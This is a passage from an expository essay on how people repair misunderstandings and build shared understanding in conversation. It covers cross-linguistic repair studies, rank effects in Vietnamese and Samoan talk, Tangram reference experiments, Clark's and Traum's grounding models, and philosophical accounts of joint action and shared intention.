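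The researchers call this the specificity principle: people choose the most specific form they can. They see altruism in it, because a selfish listener could just say "Huh?" and leave the other person to do the work. But listeners who ask "Who?" also get their answer sooner and show that they were paying attention, so the figures don't separate kindness from self-interest. The researchers also couldn't directly observe which forms a listener could have used at a given moment. The 39% of open requests under good conditions may come from trouble that the recordings didn't show, or from listeners who could have been more specific and didn't bother.

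Next the team compared the length of each repair with the length of the turn it repaired. A repair takes two turns, so if all turns were equally long, it would be twice as long as the trouble source. Instead, the trouble source was on average 1.2 times as long as both repair turns together (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.47). When the researchers matched repairs with randomly chosen trouble sources, the repairs were about 1.7 times as long as the trouble sources. They call this conservation, and the table shows how it arises. "Huh?" takes almost no time, but the speaker then has to repeat nearly everything, whereas a longer question lets the speaker repeat less.

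The last principle is division of labour. When listeners asked more specific questions, they contributed a larger share of the words in the repair, and this pattern too did not differ detectably between the languages. The result fits the idea psychologists took from experiments on naming abstract figures, that partners try to limit their joint effort and not only their own.

Length is a rough measure of effort, however, because it leaves out the thinking each person does. After "Huh?" the speaker has to work out whether the listener missed a word, didn't know the person or couldn't believe the news. The listener who offers "She had a boy?" has also done some guessing.

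### What twelve languages can show

The study makes it hard to argue that each culture has its own way of dealing with trouble in conversation. A language could have had only "Huh?", much as some languages have no number words beyond "two" and "many", but the researchers found none like that. The study is weaker evidence that all the languages handle trouble identically. Speakers of some languages used open requests more often than speakers of others, though the same circumstances made these requests more or less common across the languages. "No significant difference" also means less with about 170 cases per language, since the study could easily have missed small differences.

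The twelve languages are a tiny fraction of the world's several thousand, and five of them belong to one family. All the recordings are of relatives and friends at ease with one another, whereas a witness in court or a new employee may not feel free to ask "Who?" every couple of minutes.

Repair also depends on someone being there to complete it. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that users widely start repairs but often leave them uncompleted. Sibbie's friend could hardly have ignored "Who?" from someone in the same conversation, but people can leave a question on a website unanswered without having to explain why.

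Repair does not seem to need an established language. Planer and Reed, in *Interactive Repair in Homesign Reveals the Theory-of-Mind Abilities*, discuss it in homesign, the gestures that deaf people develop with those around them when they have no shared sign language. Repair does not need the voice either, as the Argentine Sign Language recordings showed. *Eyebrow movements as signals of communicative problems in human face-to-face interaction* uses the same three types to study what listeners do with their faces. The 2015 paper also suggests that only humans have a system like this. That is harder to establish from human conversations alone, and researchers have since begun to look for repair among chimpanzees, in the study *When grooming stalls*.

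### Who may say "Huh?" to whom

*Interactive repair and the foundations of language* (Dingemanse and Enfield, 2024) reviews research on repair across the cognitive sciences. It connects repair with language's ability to refer to itself and with accountability, since people use repair to hold one another publicly to social norms. Norms about rank matter a good deal.

In Vietnamese, speakers usually refer to themselves and each other with kin terms such as "elder sister" and "younger sibling", so their words show who counts as senior, even among friends. Sidnell and Vũ (2024), in *On the division of labor in the maintenance of intersubjectivity*, studied 96 repairs that listeners started in conversations among 19 people in Hanoi cafés and restaurants. Listeners used "huh?" or a similar interjection fifteen times with someone of unequal rank, and in thirteen of those cases a senior was speaking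 to a junior.

One of the two exceptions involved a waitress whose T-shirt had large wings printed on it. A customer, Kiên, asked whether she could fly in it. She could not have expected the question, and said "Dạ?", a particle that also expresses deference. He asked again, and she said she was just about to fly.

Juniors tended to check what a senior had said by repeating it with a question particle, and they produced 21 of the 30 cases of this kind. Anh asked her senior colleague Dung whether she was going on the next day's work trip. Dung said yes, and Anh asked, "Tomorrow you're going?" Dung nodded, then asked whether Anh was going. Anh said no, and Dung asked nothing further.

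Anh had evidently heard the answer, since she could repeat it. Sidnell and Vũ think juniors often use these questions to show a senior that they are listening, and conclude that juniors do more to maintain mutual understanding. Their evidence for "huh?" comes from only three conversations, and they found no clear difference by rank in who offered candidate understandings. Still, their findings suggest another reading of the altruism in the larger study, which is that some listeners may have taken on extra work because they were talking to their elders. The factors that Dingemanse and colleagues list include noise, distraction and gaze, but not rank.

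Ochs found that in Samoa, too, rank affects how listeners respond when they have not understood. She distinguished the "minimal grasp", in which the listener asks the speaker to repeat something, from the "expressed guess", in which the listener suggests what the speaker meant. In a review of Ochs's book on how Samoan children learn to talk, Mageo (1992), another ethnographer of Samoa, says that Samoans prefer the minimal grasp. Mageo connects this with a belief that nobody can know what is in another person's mind, and with a hierarchy in which one does not question authority "even as to what they mean to say". Someone who needs to know more about an elder's instructions asks other people of the same rank. American parents guess what a baby's babble means and put it into words, while Samoan adults treat it as nonsense and encourage the child to imitate them.

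In *Syncretic Practice*, Reynolds (1996) studied families in Samoa and Samoan families in Los Angeles. She reports that children may use a minimal grasp, such as "huh?", with adults, but not other ways of starting a repair. When a mother told her daughter Luina to "look at that right there", Luina said "huh?" and her mother repeated it. Reynolds gives only this one example. If she is right, a respectful Samoan child can say "huh?" to an adult, which would be rude in Hanoi.

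Anthropologists have recorded the belief that other minds are closed to us in many places, particularly in New Guinea. Rumsey's *Intersubjectivity, deception and the 'opacity of other minds'* examines it in the Ku Waru region of the Papua New Guinea highlands. *Think Twice*, on the Korowai of West Papua, argues that statements of this belief express a fear of how unpredictable other people can be and a wish to respect their freedom to act as they choose, rather than a theory of knowledge. People who make such statements may therefore still guess at what others mean. If something similar holds in Samoa, a listener who says "huh?" may have a perfectly good guess and think it wrong to say it aloud. Samoan was not among the twelve languages, so Ochs's findings don't contradict the larger study. They do show that people who have a way to offer a guess may not be free to use it with everyone.

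### Whose words count

A question like "Who?" is better evidence than most replies of how a listener took an utterance, because it locates the problem. "Huh?" is much less informative, and in Hanoi it may reveal more about rank than about hearing. People also use these forms when nothing has gone wrong. *Other-initiated repair in English* (Kendrick 2015) reports that a substantial proportion of the cases served other purposes, some of them not serious. Mai, a Vietnamese speaker, said "What?" in an exaggerated tone when she learned that a guest had brought up the question of paying at a party for a colleague's daughter. She got the remark repeated in full, but she was also expressing surprise.

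A restricted offer does more to settle what the parties may treat as meant. The listener puts the speaker's meaning into words, and the speaker accepts or rejects the wording. Therapists and interviewers do this too when they restate what someone has told them. In one conversation, three men who run a software company in Hanoi were discussing its money. One of them, Ba, said he wasn't talking about a hundred million dong that another had mentioned. Hoàn asked, "You excluded that amount?" and Ba said yes, that was for equipment. Hoàn then asked, "Meaning the other part is what they invested?" Ba replied, "What? No, we borrowed that!"

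After this, all three could take it that Ba had left out the hundred million, although Hoàn had supplied the words. They could no longer treat the rest as an investment. Hoàn's second guess was reasonable, and he might have acted on it if he had kept it to himself, as Zebrach did with the shelters. Instead he said it aloud, which gave Ba the chance to reject it.

Ba's refusal is a difficulty for the claim that meaning is incomplete until the reply. He knew that they had borrowed the money, so he could tell that Hoàn had got it wrong. Acceptances are less clear. Mai, asked by her junior colleague Lệ what she was drinking, said "Jelly." Lệ said, "Coffee jelly? Uh, yogurt with jelly?" and Mai said yes. Lệ's version is fuller than Mai's, but Mai knew what was in her glass. A defender of the constitution claim would want a case in which the speaker said yes to something she had not yet decided.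 Some of the restricted offers in the 2,053 cases may have got such an answer, but the researchers coded the form and length of what people said, which would not show whether the speaker had already decided.

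## Naming abstract figures: how two people settle a reference

Lệ could suggest "yogurt with jelly" because she and Mai already had words for what was in the glass. To watch two people settle on a name from scratch, psychologists use Tangram figures, silhouettes made from the seven pieces of a Chinese puzzle. A figure may look a bit like a dancer or a rabbit, but it has no accepted name. According to *Direct and indirect linguistic measures of common ground in dialogue studies*, a systematic review, this makes the figures useful for studying common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that people share and believe they share. Partners start with no common ground about what to call the shapes, so they have to build it.

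In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) sat two Stanford students at tables with an opaque screen between them. Each had cards showing the same twelve figures. One student, the director, had his cards in a set order, and the other, the matcher, had hers in a random one. He had to get her to put her cards in the same order as his, and they could talk as much as they needed. The experimenters then told the students about any mismatches, rearranged both sets of cards and had the students start again.

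Eight pairs did this six times each, which took them about 25 minutes. They put only 2% of the figures in the wrong place. Directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the sixth, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one.

One director first said that a figure looked like "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". On the second trial he called it "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a rising tone, as though checking that the matcher remembered. He dropped the questioning tone on the third trial, and from the fourth trial on he called the figure just "the ice skater".

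He also changed from "a person" to "the person". On the first trial every director described the figures, usually by saying what they looked like. On later trials, 89% of their opening remarks about a figure identified it with a definite phrase such as "the rabbit". Directors could have done this from the start, since they knew the matcher had the same cards. In a pilot experiment with pictures of six common animals, many of them did, saying things like "Number 4 is the zebra". People already know how to see a zebra, but the partners had to agree on a way of seeing a Tangram before the director could use "the ice skater" to remind the matcher of that agreement.

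### The speaker's phrase and the hearer's part in it

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs call the usual account of reference the literary model, because it has speakers refer to things as if they were writing for distant readers. On this account, if Elizabeth says "the clown with a red nose" to let Sam know which clown she means, her act of referring starts with "the" and ends with "nose". Sam may or may not work out which clown she means, but nothing he does is part of her referring. *Changing ideas about reference* (Clark and Bangerter, 2004) gives as an example the philosopher John Searle's 1969 account, in which speakers refer by producing an expression with the intention that it pick something out for their addressees.

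People in conversation often check that the listener is following while they refer to something. Someone explaining over the telephone how to put a pump together said, "Okay now, the small blue cap we talked about before?" This is a trial noun phrase, which a speaker says with rising intonation to ask whether the listener has identified the thing. The listener said "Yeah." The speaker then told him to put the cap over "the hole on the side of that tube", waited for another "Yeah", and then added that he meant the hole nearest to the top. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs call this second description an instalment noun phrase, which a speaker delivers in parts, pausing for acceptance after each.

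Sometimes the listener supplies the noun phrase, which is then called a proxy noun phrase. One speaker said, "That tree has, uh, uh," the other said "tentworms," and the first said "Yeah." Another speaker mentioned "the Fords?", got no answer, tried "Mrs. Holmes Ford?" and then "the cellist?", and went on with her story once the listener said, "Oh yes." It would be odd to say that she had finished referring to the Fords at her first attempt.

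The matchers also asked fewer questions as the trials went on. On the first trial they asked for more description of 36% of the figures, and for 37% they added a detail of their own and asked whether it was right. One director described a figure as "the guy reading" with his book held to the left, and the matcher asked, "Okay, kind of standing up?" By the last trial these rates had fallen to 3% and 2%. Usually the director just gave a phrase and the matcher said "Okay."

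Matchers occasionally replaced the director's description. One director described a figure as a person carrying something that stuck out to the left and looked like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked, "The guy that's pointing to the left again?" The director laughed and said, "Yeah, pointing to the left, that's it!" On the next trial he called the figure "the guy pointing to the left".

The matcher's reply didn't help to determine which figure the director meant, although his saying "that's it" of a description he hadn't thought of looks like support for the constitution claim. He had the card in front of him all along and could have told her if she had picked up the wrong one. Her reply did give them a way of seeing the figure, which they went on using, and the settlement claim covers that well enough. Some pairs never agreed on a way of seeing a figure, but talking about "your monk and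 my machine-gun" worked too.

### Doing less work together

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain these habits by a principle of least collaborative effort, which says that partners try to limit the work they do together from the start of a reference until they accept it. The older idea of least effort, that a speaker looks for the shortest phrase that will identify the thing, doesn't explain why anyone would begin with "what's-his-name" or with a phrase she suspects won't do. Both make sense if partners are trying to limit their joint work. The speaker may not have time to plan a better phrase, may think the full description is too much to take in at once, or may not know what the listener will recognise. In such cases, trying something and letting the listener help takes less joint work.

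They also apply the principle to the choice of description. Directors could describe a figure by what it resembled or by its geometry, for example as a diamond on top of a square. On the first trial, directors introduced resemblances 80 times, and 93% of the time the resemblance came first or alone. By the sixth trial, 77% of the definite references relied on resemblance alone. Two people who agree that a figure is an ice skater have an idea of what all its parts are, while two who agree only that it has a diamond on top still have to sort out the rest.

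Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also tested their account against a simple theory of information. As a trial went on, fewer figures remained, so directors needed to say less to distinguish the right one. Descriptions shortened by 4.6 words per position on the first trial but by only 0.4 on the sixth, although the number of remaining figures fell in the same way. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs take this to show that directors were by then relying on descriptions they had already agreed with their partners. The comparison is a little unfair to the rival theory, because sixth-trial descriptions averaged only eight words and could not have kept shortening by 4.6 words per position.

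Practice alone could also shorten descriptions, and the study did not include directors who worked without replies. Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer, who devised the original version of the task in the 1960s, did compare speakers with and without feedback. Catchpole (2006), in *Interaction in dialogue*, an Edinburgh doctoral thesis, reports that their speakers shortened repeated descriptions in both conditions, but most with feedback. So practice probably explains some of the fall from 41 words to 8. Partners may also repeat each other's words automatically, a rival explanation that other experiments have investigated.

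### Has Alan asked his question?

Clark extended this account from naming things to everything people say in conversation. In *Contributing to Discourse*, Clark and Schaefer (1989) call the unit of conversation a contribution. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) explain how it works and compare talking to playing a duet. Clark later developed this idea into a theory of joint action.

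A contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker, A, produces an utterance for the hearer, B, to consider. He assumes that he can believe she understands what he means if she gives him strong enough evidence. In the acceptance phase, B gives evidence that she believes she understands, and assumes that A will also believe she understands once he notices the evidence.

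Clark and Brennan work through an exchange from a corpus of recorded English conversation between two speakers they call Alan and Barbara. Alan says, "Now, um, do you and your husband have a j- car". Barbara says "have a car?", Alan says "Yeah," and Barbara says "No."

Alan's whole first turn is the presentation, including the "um" and the stray "j-", which Barbara has to recognise as not part of the question. When he finishes, she apparently thinks that she has understood the first part but only heard the last few words, and is not sure what he meant by them. Her "have a car?" opens the acceptance phase. It is also a small presentation, which Alan accepts with "Yeah." Barbara can now answer "No", which gives Alan the evidence he needs that she has understood. Her answer completes the acceptance of his question and begins the next contribution.

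Clark and Brennan say that Alan hadn't managed to ask Barbara whether they had a car until she understood him. In a footnote they add that "ask" has two senses. A person can ask by producing a question or by getting someone to recognise what he wants to know, and they use the second sense. Alan had asked in the first sense before Barbara replied. In their definitions of both phases, "what A means" is also something B has to understand. A follower of Grice could accept the whole model as an account of how Alan finds out whether he has got his meaning across. The model supports the claims that replies are evidence and that people use them to settle what they may take for granted, but it does not imply that Alan's meaning was unfinished.

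People look for positive evidence that the other person has understood, and don't just wait for signs of trouble. Clark and Schaefer distinguish five kinds, which they rank from strongest to weakest:

| Evidence | What the listener does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Repeats some or all of the words | A caller to directory enquiries repeats "12345" |
| Demonstration | Shows what she took the words to mean | "Joe Wright you mean?" after "that young gentleman from the park" |
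| Acknowledgement | Nods or says "uh huh" | "m" while someone describes a seminar |
| Relevant next turn | Does what should come next | Barbara's "No" |
| Continued attention | Goes on looking and listening | Turning to face the speaker |

How much evidence of understanding people want depends on what they are doing. They try to reach the point where both believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", which Clark and his colleagues call the grounding criterion. When someone tells you where he lives, you will want to get every turning right if you have to drive there, but probably not if he is only making conversation at a party. In British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated the number the operator gave them more than 70% of the time. Partners can also have different standards. A father teaching his five-year-old son a game may keep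 checking long after the boy thinks he has understood.

The criterion concerns what both people believe, so they can meet it even when the listener has understood nothing. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs describe the pressure on her to accept. If she says she doesn't follow, she suggests that the speaker explained badly, risks looking stupid, and makes more work for both of them. So she nods and hopes to understand later. Ruth met the criterion in the same way, but as the speaker, when she said "Thanks" to Colin in the story about the window.

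### What a reply costs

Clark and Brennan list eight features of a medium that affect how much effort grounding takes. In face-to-face conversation, people share a place, see and hear each other, receive words as they are spoken, can signal at the same time, and keep their turns in order. On the telephone, they no longer share a place or see each other. Email lacks all six features, but people can reread messages and revise them before sending.

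Each feature makes particular ways of grounding easier or harder. Face to face, a listener can say "okay" at the right moment without interrupting. In a typed conversation, her "okay" may arrive too late or get in the way of the next sentence. A speaker who pauses for half a minute to find the right words will worry the person opposite, but a letter writer can pause that long unnoticed. Letter writers therefore have time to plan each sentence, and they need to, because correcting a misunderstanding may take another exchange of letters.

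In an experiment by Philip Cohen, one person instructed a partner in assembling a pump, with some pairs talking by telephone and others typing. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs report that instructors on the telephone were more likely than those who typed to ask their partners to identify a part before going on. The typists apparently found so many small checks too slow.

David Traum, a computer scientist who builds dialogue systems, compares how often people responded in ways that helped to ground what their partners said in two other sets of data. When people solved problems by speaking, more than 93% of substantive turns got such a response. When people solved a mystery in a text-based virtual world with a shared whiteboard, 41% of their communications did. The tasks differed as well as the media, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the effort of typing. But writing on a whiteboard stays visible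 to both partners, so they have less reason to say they have read it.

### Does an acceptance need accepting?

The contribution model leads to a regress if it is followed strictly. Traum, in *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems*, points out that if every acceptance is itself a presentation, then someone has to accept it, and then someone has to accept that acceptance, so nothing would ever become common ground. Here the two people talking face the regress themselves, whereas in the case of Annie and the shelters it concerned how an outside analyst can know what a turn meant.

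Clark and Brennan reply that some kinds of evidence don't need a separate acceptance. Barbara shows that she has understood by answering "No" and going straight on to the next thing, and a listener can show understanding just by continuing to listen. Clark and Schaefer also suggest that each acceptance needs weaker evidence than the last. Suppose A reads out a book number as "F six two". B repeats it, A says "Yes," B says "Thanks very much," and nobody feels the need to acknowledge the thanks. Traum answers that if the evidence keeps getting weaker, it must at some point reach zero, and that the model gives no way to distinguish needing hardly any evidence from needing none.

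In *On Clark and Schaefer's Contribution Model and its applicability to Human-Computer Collaboration*, Traum recounts how his view of what needs no acceptance has changed. He first exempted only acknowledgements, then simple agreement as well. His later hypothesis is that anything that looks back to an earlier turn, such as an answer, needs no acknowledgement for the part of it that looks back.

Traum also doubts the ranking of the evidence. Somebody can repeat a number perfectly without understanding what it is for, so a demonstration is usually better evidence of understanding than a display. A person may also go on with the conversation only because they noticed nothing. If B says "mhm" while A is telling a story, and A carries on, A may or may not have heard it. Traum's test is whether A's next remark would have made sense without what B said. "No" makes no sense unless somebody has asked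 a question, so it is strong evidence that Barbara heard one.

A further objection is that Clark and Schaefer's model describes finished conversations better than ones in progress, which is a problem for any person or computer system that has to decide what to do mid-conversation. Suppose that A says, "Move the boxcar to Corning," and then, "and load it with oranges," and B says "ok". Clark and Schaefer count this as one contribution. If B also says "ok" after "Corning", they count two. But when A has just said "Corning", the two conversations are identical, so B can't tell whether the presentation is over.

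In Traum's alternative, which has no phases, each utterance performs one or more grounding acts on a unit of content. The seven acts are starting a unit, continuing it, acknowledging it, repairing it, asking for a repair, asking for an acknowledgement, and cancelling it. After each act the unit is in a definite state, such as awaiting acknowledgement, awaiting repair, or grounded, and both parties can tell which.

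In these terms, Alan's question starts a unit that awaits acknowledgement. Barbara's "have a car?" asks for a repair. Alan's "Yeah" makes the repair by confirming her guess, so the unit awaits acknowledgement again, and her "No" grounds it. These terms also fit the boxcar example, where an "ok" after "Corning" grounds what A has said so far, and A's mention of the oranges starts a new unit. An acknowledgement does not itself need to be acknowledged. A speaker can still repair a grounded unit a little later, as Annie did when Zebrach began pointing at shelters.

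The scheme is easier to build into a computer than Clark and Schaefer's, but it achieves this by simplifying. Content is either grounded or not, with nothing in between, and Traum admits that this is wrong. He also admits that it is often hard to say which act a person has performed. Someone who repeats "to Corning" may be confirming, correcting or asking. To bring back degrees of understanding, and the differences between media, he suggests working out how useful an act would be:

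U(α, μ) ≈ GC(μ) × [G(μ, α) − G(μ)] / C(α)

Here μ is some content and α is something a person might do to ground it. GC is how important it is to ground the content, G(μ) is how well grounded it is already, G(μ, α) is how well grounded it would be after the act, and C is how much effort the act would take. Repeating a telephone number scores highly, because a mistake would matter, the repetition removes most of the doubt, and it takes two seconds. Nodding at a note on a whiteboard scores low. Traum calls the formula an initial attempt, and nobody has a unit for measuring groundedness, so it is useful for organising the considerations but not for making very exact predictions.

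### Hearing every word

If listeners help to settle what a speaker refers to, someone who hears the whole conversation but can't take part should understand less of it. Michael Schober and Clark tested this in 1989 by having overhearers try to arrange the same figures while listening to a director and a matcher. *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium*, a later study, summarises their finding that overhearers did worse than matchers even when they heard the entire conversation. Those who began listening late, when the pair had already shortened their descriptions, did worse than those who had listened from the start.

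This is the main evidence that taking part matters. It is hard to explain on the literary model, because overhearers heard the same phrases as the matchers and should have been able to make the same inferences. Schober and Clark explain it by grounding. The director moved on when the matcher had found the figure, whether or not the overhearer had. If the matcher saw an ice skater and the overhearer saw a ballerina, the director would never find out.

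The result doesn't require everything in Clark's theory, though. A matcher can say "Uh" and get a better description, or ask the director to wait while she looks. This helps her even if neither of them forms any belief about what the other believes. Traum makes this point about experiments on grounding in general. He thinks one person's understanding, rather than mutual understanding, can often explain their results.

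Another possibility is that people listen better when someone is talking to them. Catchpole proposes testing this by giving addressees and overhearers a monologue. Neither can reply, so if addressees still do better, the advantage that Schober and Clark found may come from their role rather than from anything they do. Outside the laboratory, overhearers are often busy with something else as well. In *Remembering conversation in group settings*, the overhearer plays computer chess in the same room while the others talk. This is realistic, but it makes it harder to separate the effect of not taking part from the effect of playing chess.

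Overhearers also get some benefit from a conversation that they can't join. Jean Fox Tree found in 1999 that they identified Tangrams more accurately after hearing a dialogue than after hearing one person describe the figures alone. She suggested that a dialogue may offer more than one way of seeing a figure, for instance as a chicken and as an ice skater. A dialogue also contains more words like "oh" and "well", which she thought may help listeners follow where the talk is going. Catchpole repeated and extended the experiment, and concluded that more interaction generally makes communication more successful for everyone, including overhearers. So overhearers could use some of what the matchers added to the dialogue, but the rest helped only the person who could ask questions.

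This has little bearing on whether replies determine what a speaker means. An overhearer who picks the wrong card has failed to find the figure the director was looking at, and that figure was the right answer before anyone spoke. The pair did create the shorthand, though, and an overhearer who starts listening at "the angel" has missed the conversation that would tell him which figure it refers to.

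It also isn't clear that a listener has to speak. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) had directors work with a new partner who had been present in different ways while the director worked with somebody else. Directors treated partners who had only overheard the earlier conversation much like newcomers, but assumed more understanding from silent side participants, who belong to a conversation even when nobody is addressing them. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024), a study of how far machine learning can model grounding, describes overhearers as spectators with no rights or responsibilities in the conversation.

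Seeing the cards may explain some of this. In *Do You Know What I Know?*, a version of the experiment with children, the side participant sat next to the director, had the same view of the figures, and could check whether each description had worked. The overhearer sat about two metres behind with her back to them and could see neither player's figures. If side participants do better in such an experiment, we can't tell whether this is because they belonged to the conversation or because they could see which figure "the rabbit" was.

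Settling a reference is more complicated in larger groups. A director with one matcher knows whose "okay" he needs, but a director with five may go on after the first "okay", leaving the other four not much better placed than overhearers unless they speak up. Overhearers understand what a large group has agreed better than what a small one has, perhaps because they hear more points of view or because people explain themselves more fully to a bigger audience. Traum did not try to extend his grounding acts beyond two people, though others have adapted the contribution model to groups.

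## Walking together: conversation as joint action and shared intention

In the Tangram experiments, the matcher and the overhearer heard the same descriptions, but only the matcher was acting together with the director. Clark thinks speaking and listening are always parts of one joint action, which people can perform only by coordinating what each of them does. Whether this makes the meaning joint as well depends on what acting together involves, which philosophers have mostly studied in activities simpler than conversation.

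### Walking side by side

Two strangers may walk along a road at the same speed, a yard apart, each aware of the other. If one of them speeds up, the other has nothing to complain about. Two friends out for a walk may look the same from a distance, but if one draws ahead without a word, the other can call out that he is going too fast, and the first ought to slow down or explain himself. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert (1990) sets out to explain this difference in *Walking Together*. She argues that walking together takes more than each person having the goal of walking side by side, because such personal goals do not explain why either has a right to rebuke the other.

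In her own account, the walkers are jointly committed to walking "as a single body". To create this joint commitment, each must express readiness for it, and both must know that the other has done so, but they don't need an explicit agreement. Each then owes it to the other to do his part, for as long as the other is also committed, and neither can cancel the commitment alone. Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, adds that each person needs the others' concurrence to leave early. Someone who wants to turn back halfway therefore asks, or at least says that he has to go.

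Critics have called this circular, because Gilbert explains acting together by a commitment to act as a body, which sounds like the same idea. Carassa and Colombetti (2009), in *Joint Meaning*, answer that she assumes only a basic human capacity to see people as doing something together. That removes the circle but leaves the central notion unanalyzed.

Michael Bratman, a philosopher known for his work on planning, tries to manage without such a notion. He argues in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* that the ability to plan one's own actions over time, with certain further elements, is enough for acting together. In a version he published in 1993, you and I share an intention to do something, J, if

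(1) I intend that we J, and you intend that we J;

(2) each of us intends that we J because of both these intentions, and in accordance with subplans of them that mesh;

(3) all of this is common knowledge between us.

If I want to walk by the river and you want to go over the hill, our subplans don't yet mesh, but we can still share the intention to walk together as long as each of us intends to settle on a route that fits both plans. Condition (2) also excludes a man who drags somebody along, since he doesn't intend the walk to come about through that person's intention.

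One objection is that I can't intend that *we* walk when your walking is up to you. Gilbert raises another. If you lose interest halfway, condition (1) no longer holds, so the shared intention is gone, and nothing in the conditions implies that you owe me an explanation. Bratman answers that people who act together usually do have such obligations, but that these come from ordinary moral principles, such as those about letting down someone you have encouraged to rely on you.

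Searle disagrees with both of them. In *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990), he holds that "we intend" is a basic kind of thought that can't be broken down into what each person intends. In his example, which Kirk Ludwig examines, people sitting in a park all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. Each of them intends only to get to the shelter. A ballet company could make the same movements as part of an outdoor performance, and each dancer would be running as her share of something that *we* are doing.

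Searle places this we-intention entirely in the individual's head. A dancer could have it even if she wrongly believed the others were dancing with her, when they were only getting out of the rain. A weakness of his view is that it explains little about what happens between people. Zaibert, in *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality*, argues that Searle has at best described collective actions, not collective intentions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle relates a person's collective intention to her individual ones, but does not explore how to extend that structure to several people.

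### At the drugstore counter

Clark (1996), in *Using Language*, starts from waltzes and piano duets. If Fred Astaire and Ginger Rogers did the same steps in separate rooms, they wouldn't be waltzing. Clark could play his half of a Mozart duet on an electronic keyboard, first by himself and then with Michael, and someone listening to that half through earphones might hear no difference. But in the duet he coordinates every note with Michael. Clark uses the term "participatory action" for an individual act that a person does only as part of a joint action, and he counts speaking and listening among these acts.

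The ladder of understanding behind "Huh?" and "Who?" is the listener's half of this theory. The speaker has a matching action at every level. In one of Clark's examples, he is at a drugstore counter and the server, Stone, says to him, "I'll be right there." Suppose that he says "Okay" and waits. Filled in for this exchange, with an invented failure at each level, the ladder looks like this:

| Level | Stone | Clark | A failure |
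|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Proposes that he wait until she can serve him | Considers this and agrees | He is in a hurry and leaves |
| 3 | Means that she will come to the counter in a moment | Understands what she means | He thinks she is going to another counter |
| 2 | Presents the words "I'll be right there" | Identifies the words | He catches only "there" |
| 1 | Speaks for him to hear | Attends to her voice | He is reading a label and doesn't notice |

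Stone begins and ends these four actions together, and she does each in order to do the one above it. *A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications* (Benotti and Blackburn, 2021) describes a consequence that Clark calls upward completion, which is that nobody can complete a level without completing those below it. If Stone's listener catches only "there", he can't work out what she means, and so he can't agree to it. He may still be at the counter when she arrives because he is looking for his wallet, but he hasn't been waiting at her suggestion.

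Success at one level is also evidence of success at the levels below, which Clark calls downward evidence. In Benotti and Blackburn's illustration, Anna tells Barny to sit down, and if he does, she can conclude that he heard and understood her. They also extend Grice's example in which A says he is out of petrol and B tells him about a garage round the corner. In their version, A goes there, comes back and says, "Ok, I got petrol at the garage. Do you think the garage was open?" The question is bizarre because A has already acted on what B told him.

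One person doesn't always do all of the speaker's or the hearer's part. When Wim asks Susan in Dutch whether she is hungry, and David interprets, Susan may attend to Wim's voice without identifying a word. She identifies David's words but attributes the question to Wim. For Clark, the joint action of meaning and understanding, at level 3, makes something a use of language. Uptake belongs to level 4, which is separate. He writes in *Using Language* that people can mean something that nobody takes up, and understand something without taking it up. For example, if Clark leaves the shop, Stone has still told him that she was coming.

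An experiment shows how closely speakers depend on their listeners. Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, had 28 pairs of students build ten Lego models. One student, the director, could see a finished model and told the other, the builder, how to copy it. For half the pairs, a low barrier hid the builder's blocks from the director. Ten more directors taped their instructions for builders to follow later.

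Pairs took much longer to build a model when the director, who gave the instructions, couldn't see the builder's blocks. Builders working from taped instructions made many more errors, although they could stop and rewind the tape as often as they liked. When the director could see the blocks, builders held one up or poised it over a likely spot, and directors often changed their sentences halfway through in response. The builder therefore helped shape the instructions, but affected only how the director described the model, which stood finished behind a screen the whole time.

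### A chat, a quarrel and an interrogation

Clark also explains what holds people to a joint activity. In *Social Actions, Social Commitments* (2006), he describes a couple he calls Ann and Burton, who were filmed assembling a TV stand. Burton picks up the top piece and says, "Now let's do this one," and Ann says, "Okay." He has made a proposal and she has taken it up, though she could have altered, rejected or disregarded it. Each now has what Clark calls a participatory commitment, a commitment to the other to do his or her part as long as the other does too. For Clark, a joint commitment is just the sum of these individual commitments, whereas Gilbert holds that it belongs to the parties together.

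Conversations often begin without any such proposal. One person at a bus stop might remark to another that the bus is late again. Bratman's conditions seem demanding for this, but they can hold if each person intends that they talk and leaves nearly everything else open. Clark similarly says that people who agree "to talk" may have only a vague idea of the subject, and that one may then draw the other into topics she didn't want. Bratman's conditions don't explain how the intentions arise, since there may be none to share until the second person answers. Searle's theory has the same gap. Gilbert's simple explanation is that the remark expresses one person's readiness to talk and the answer expresses the other's. She can also explain why it would be rude to turn away in the middle of a sentence, and why Portia took the trouble to wind up her telephone call instead of just hanging up.

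A quarrel is harder for Bratman to explain because the subplans clash. The radio host and his caller each wanted to prove the other wrong. Competitive games raise the same problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Bratman has to qualify his condition about meshing subplans to allow for them. Two chess players can't both win, but their plans must fit together on the rules. In the same way, the host and the caller took turns, answered each other, and agreed that the caller would look the matter up. On Bratman's account, they shared an intention to argue, though not one to argue about Vietnam. Searle makes a similar distinction between a prizefight, in which two men cooperate to hit each other, and one man beating up another. For Gilbert, the test is whether either man could have hung up in the middle without giving the other grounds for complaint. Storming out of a quarrel usually makes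 it worse, which suggests that the people in it owe each other something.

An interrogation may involve no shared aim. A suspect doesn't intend that he and the detective find out what he did, so he doesn't meet Bratman's first condition for the interrogation as a whole. But he still has to work with the detective on smaller things, such as understanding a question, even if he means to evade it. If he says "No comment", he has attended to the question, identified the words and understood what the detective wants, and he has refused only at level 4.

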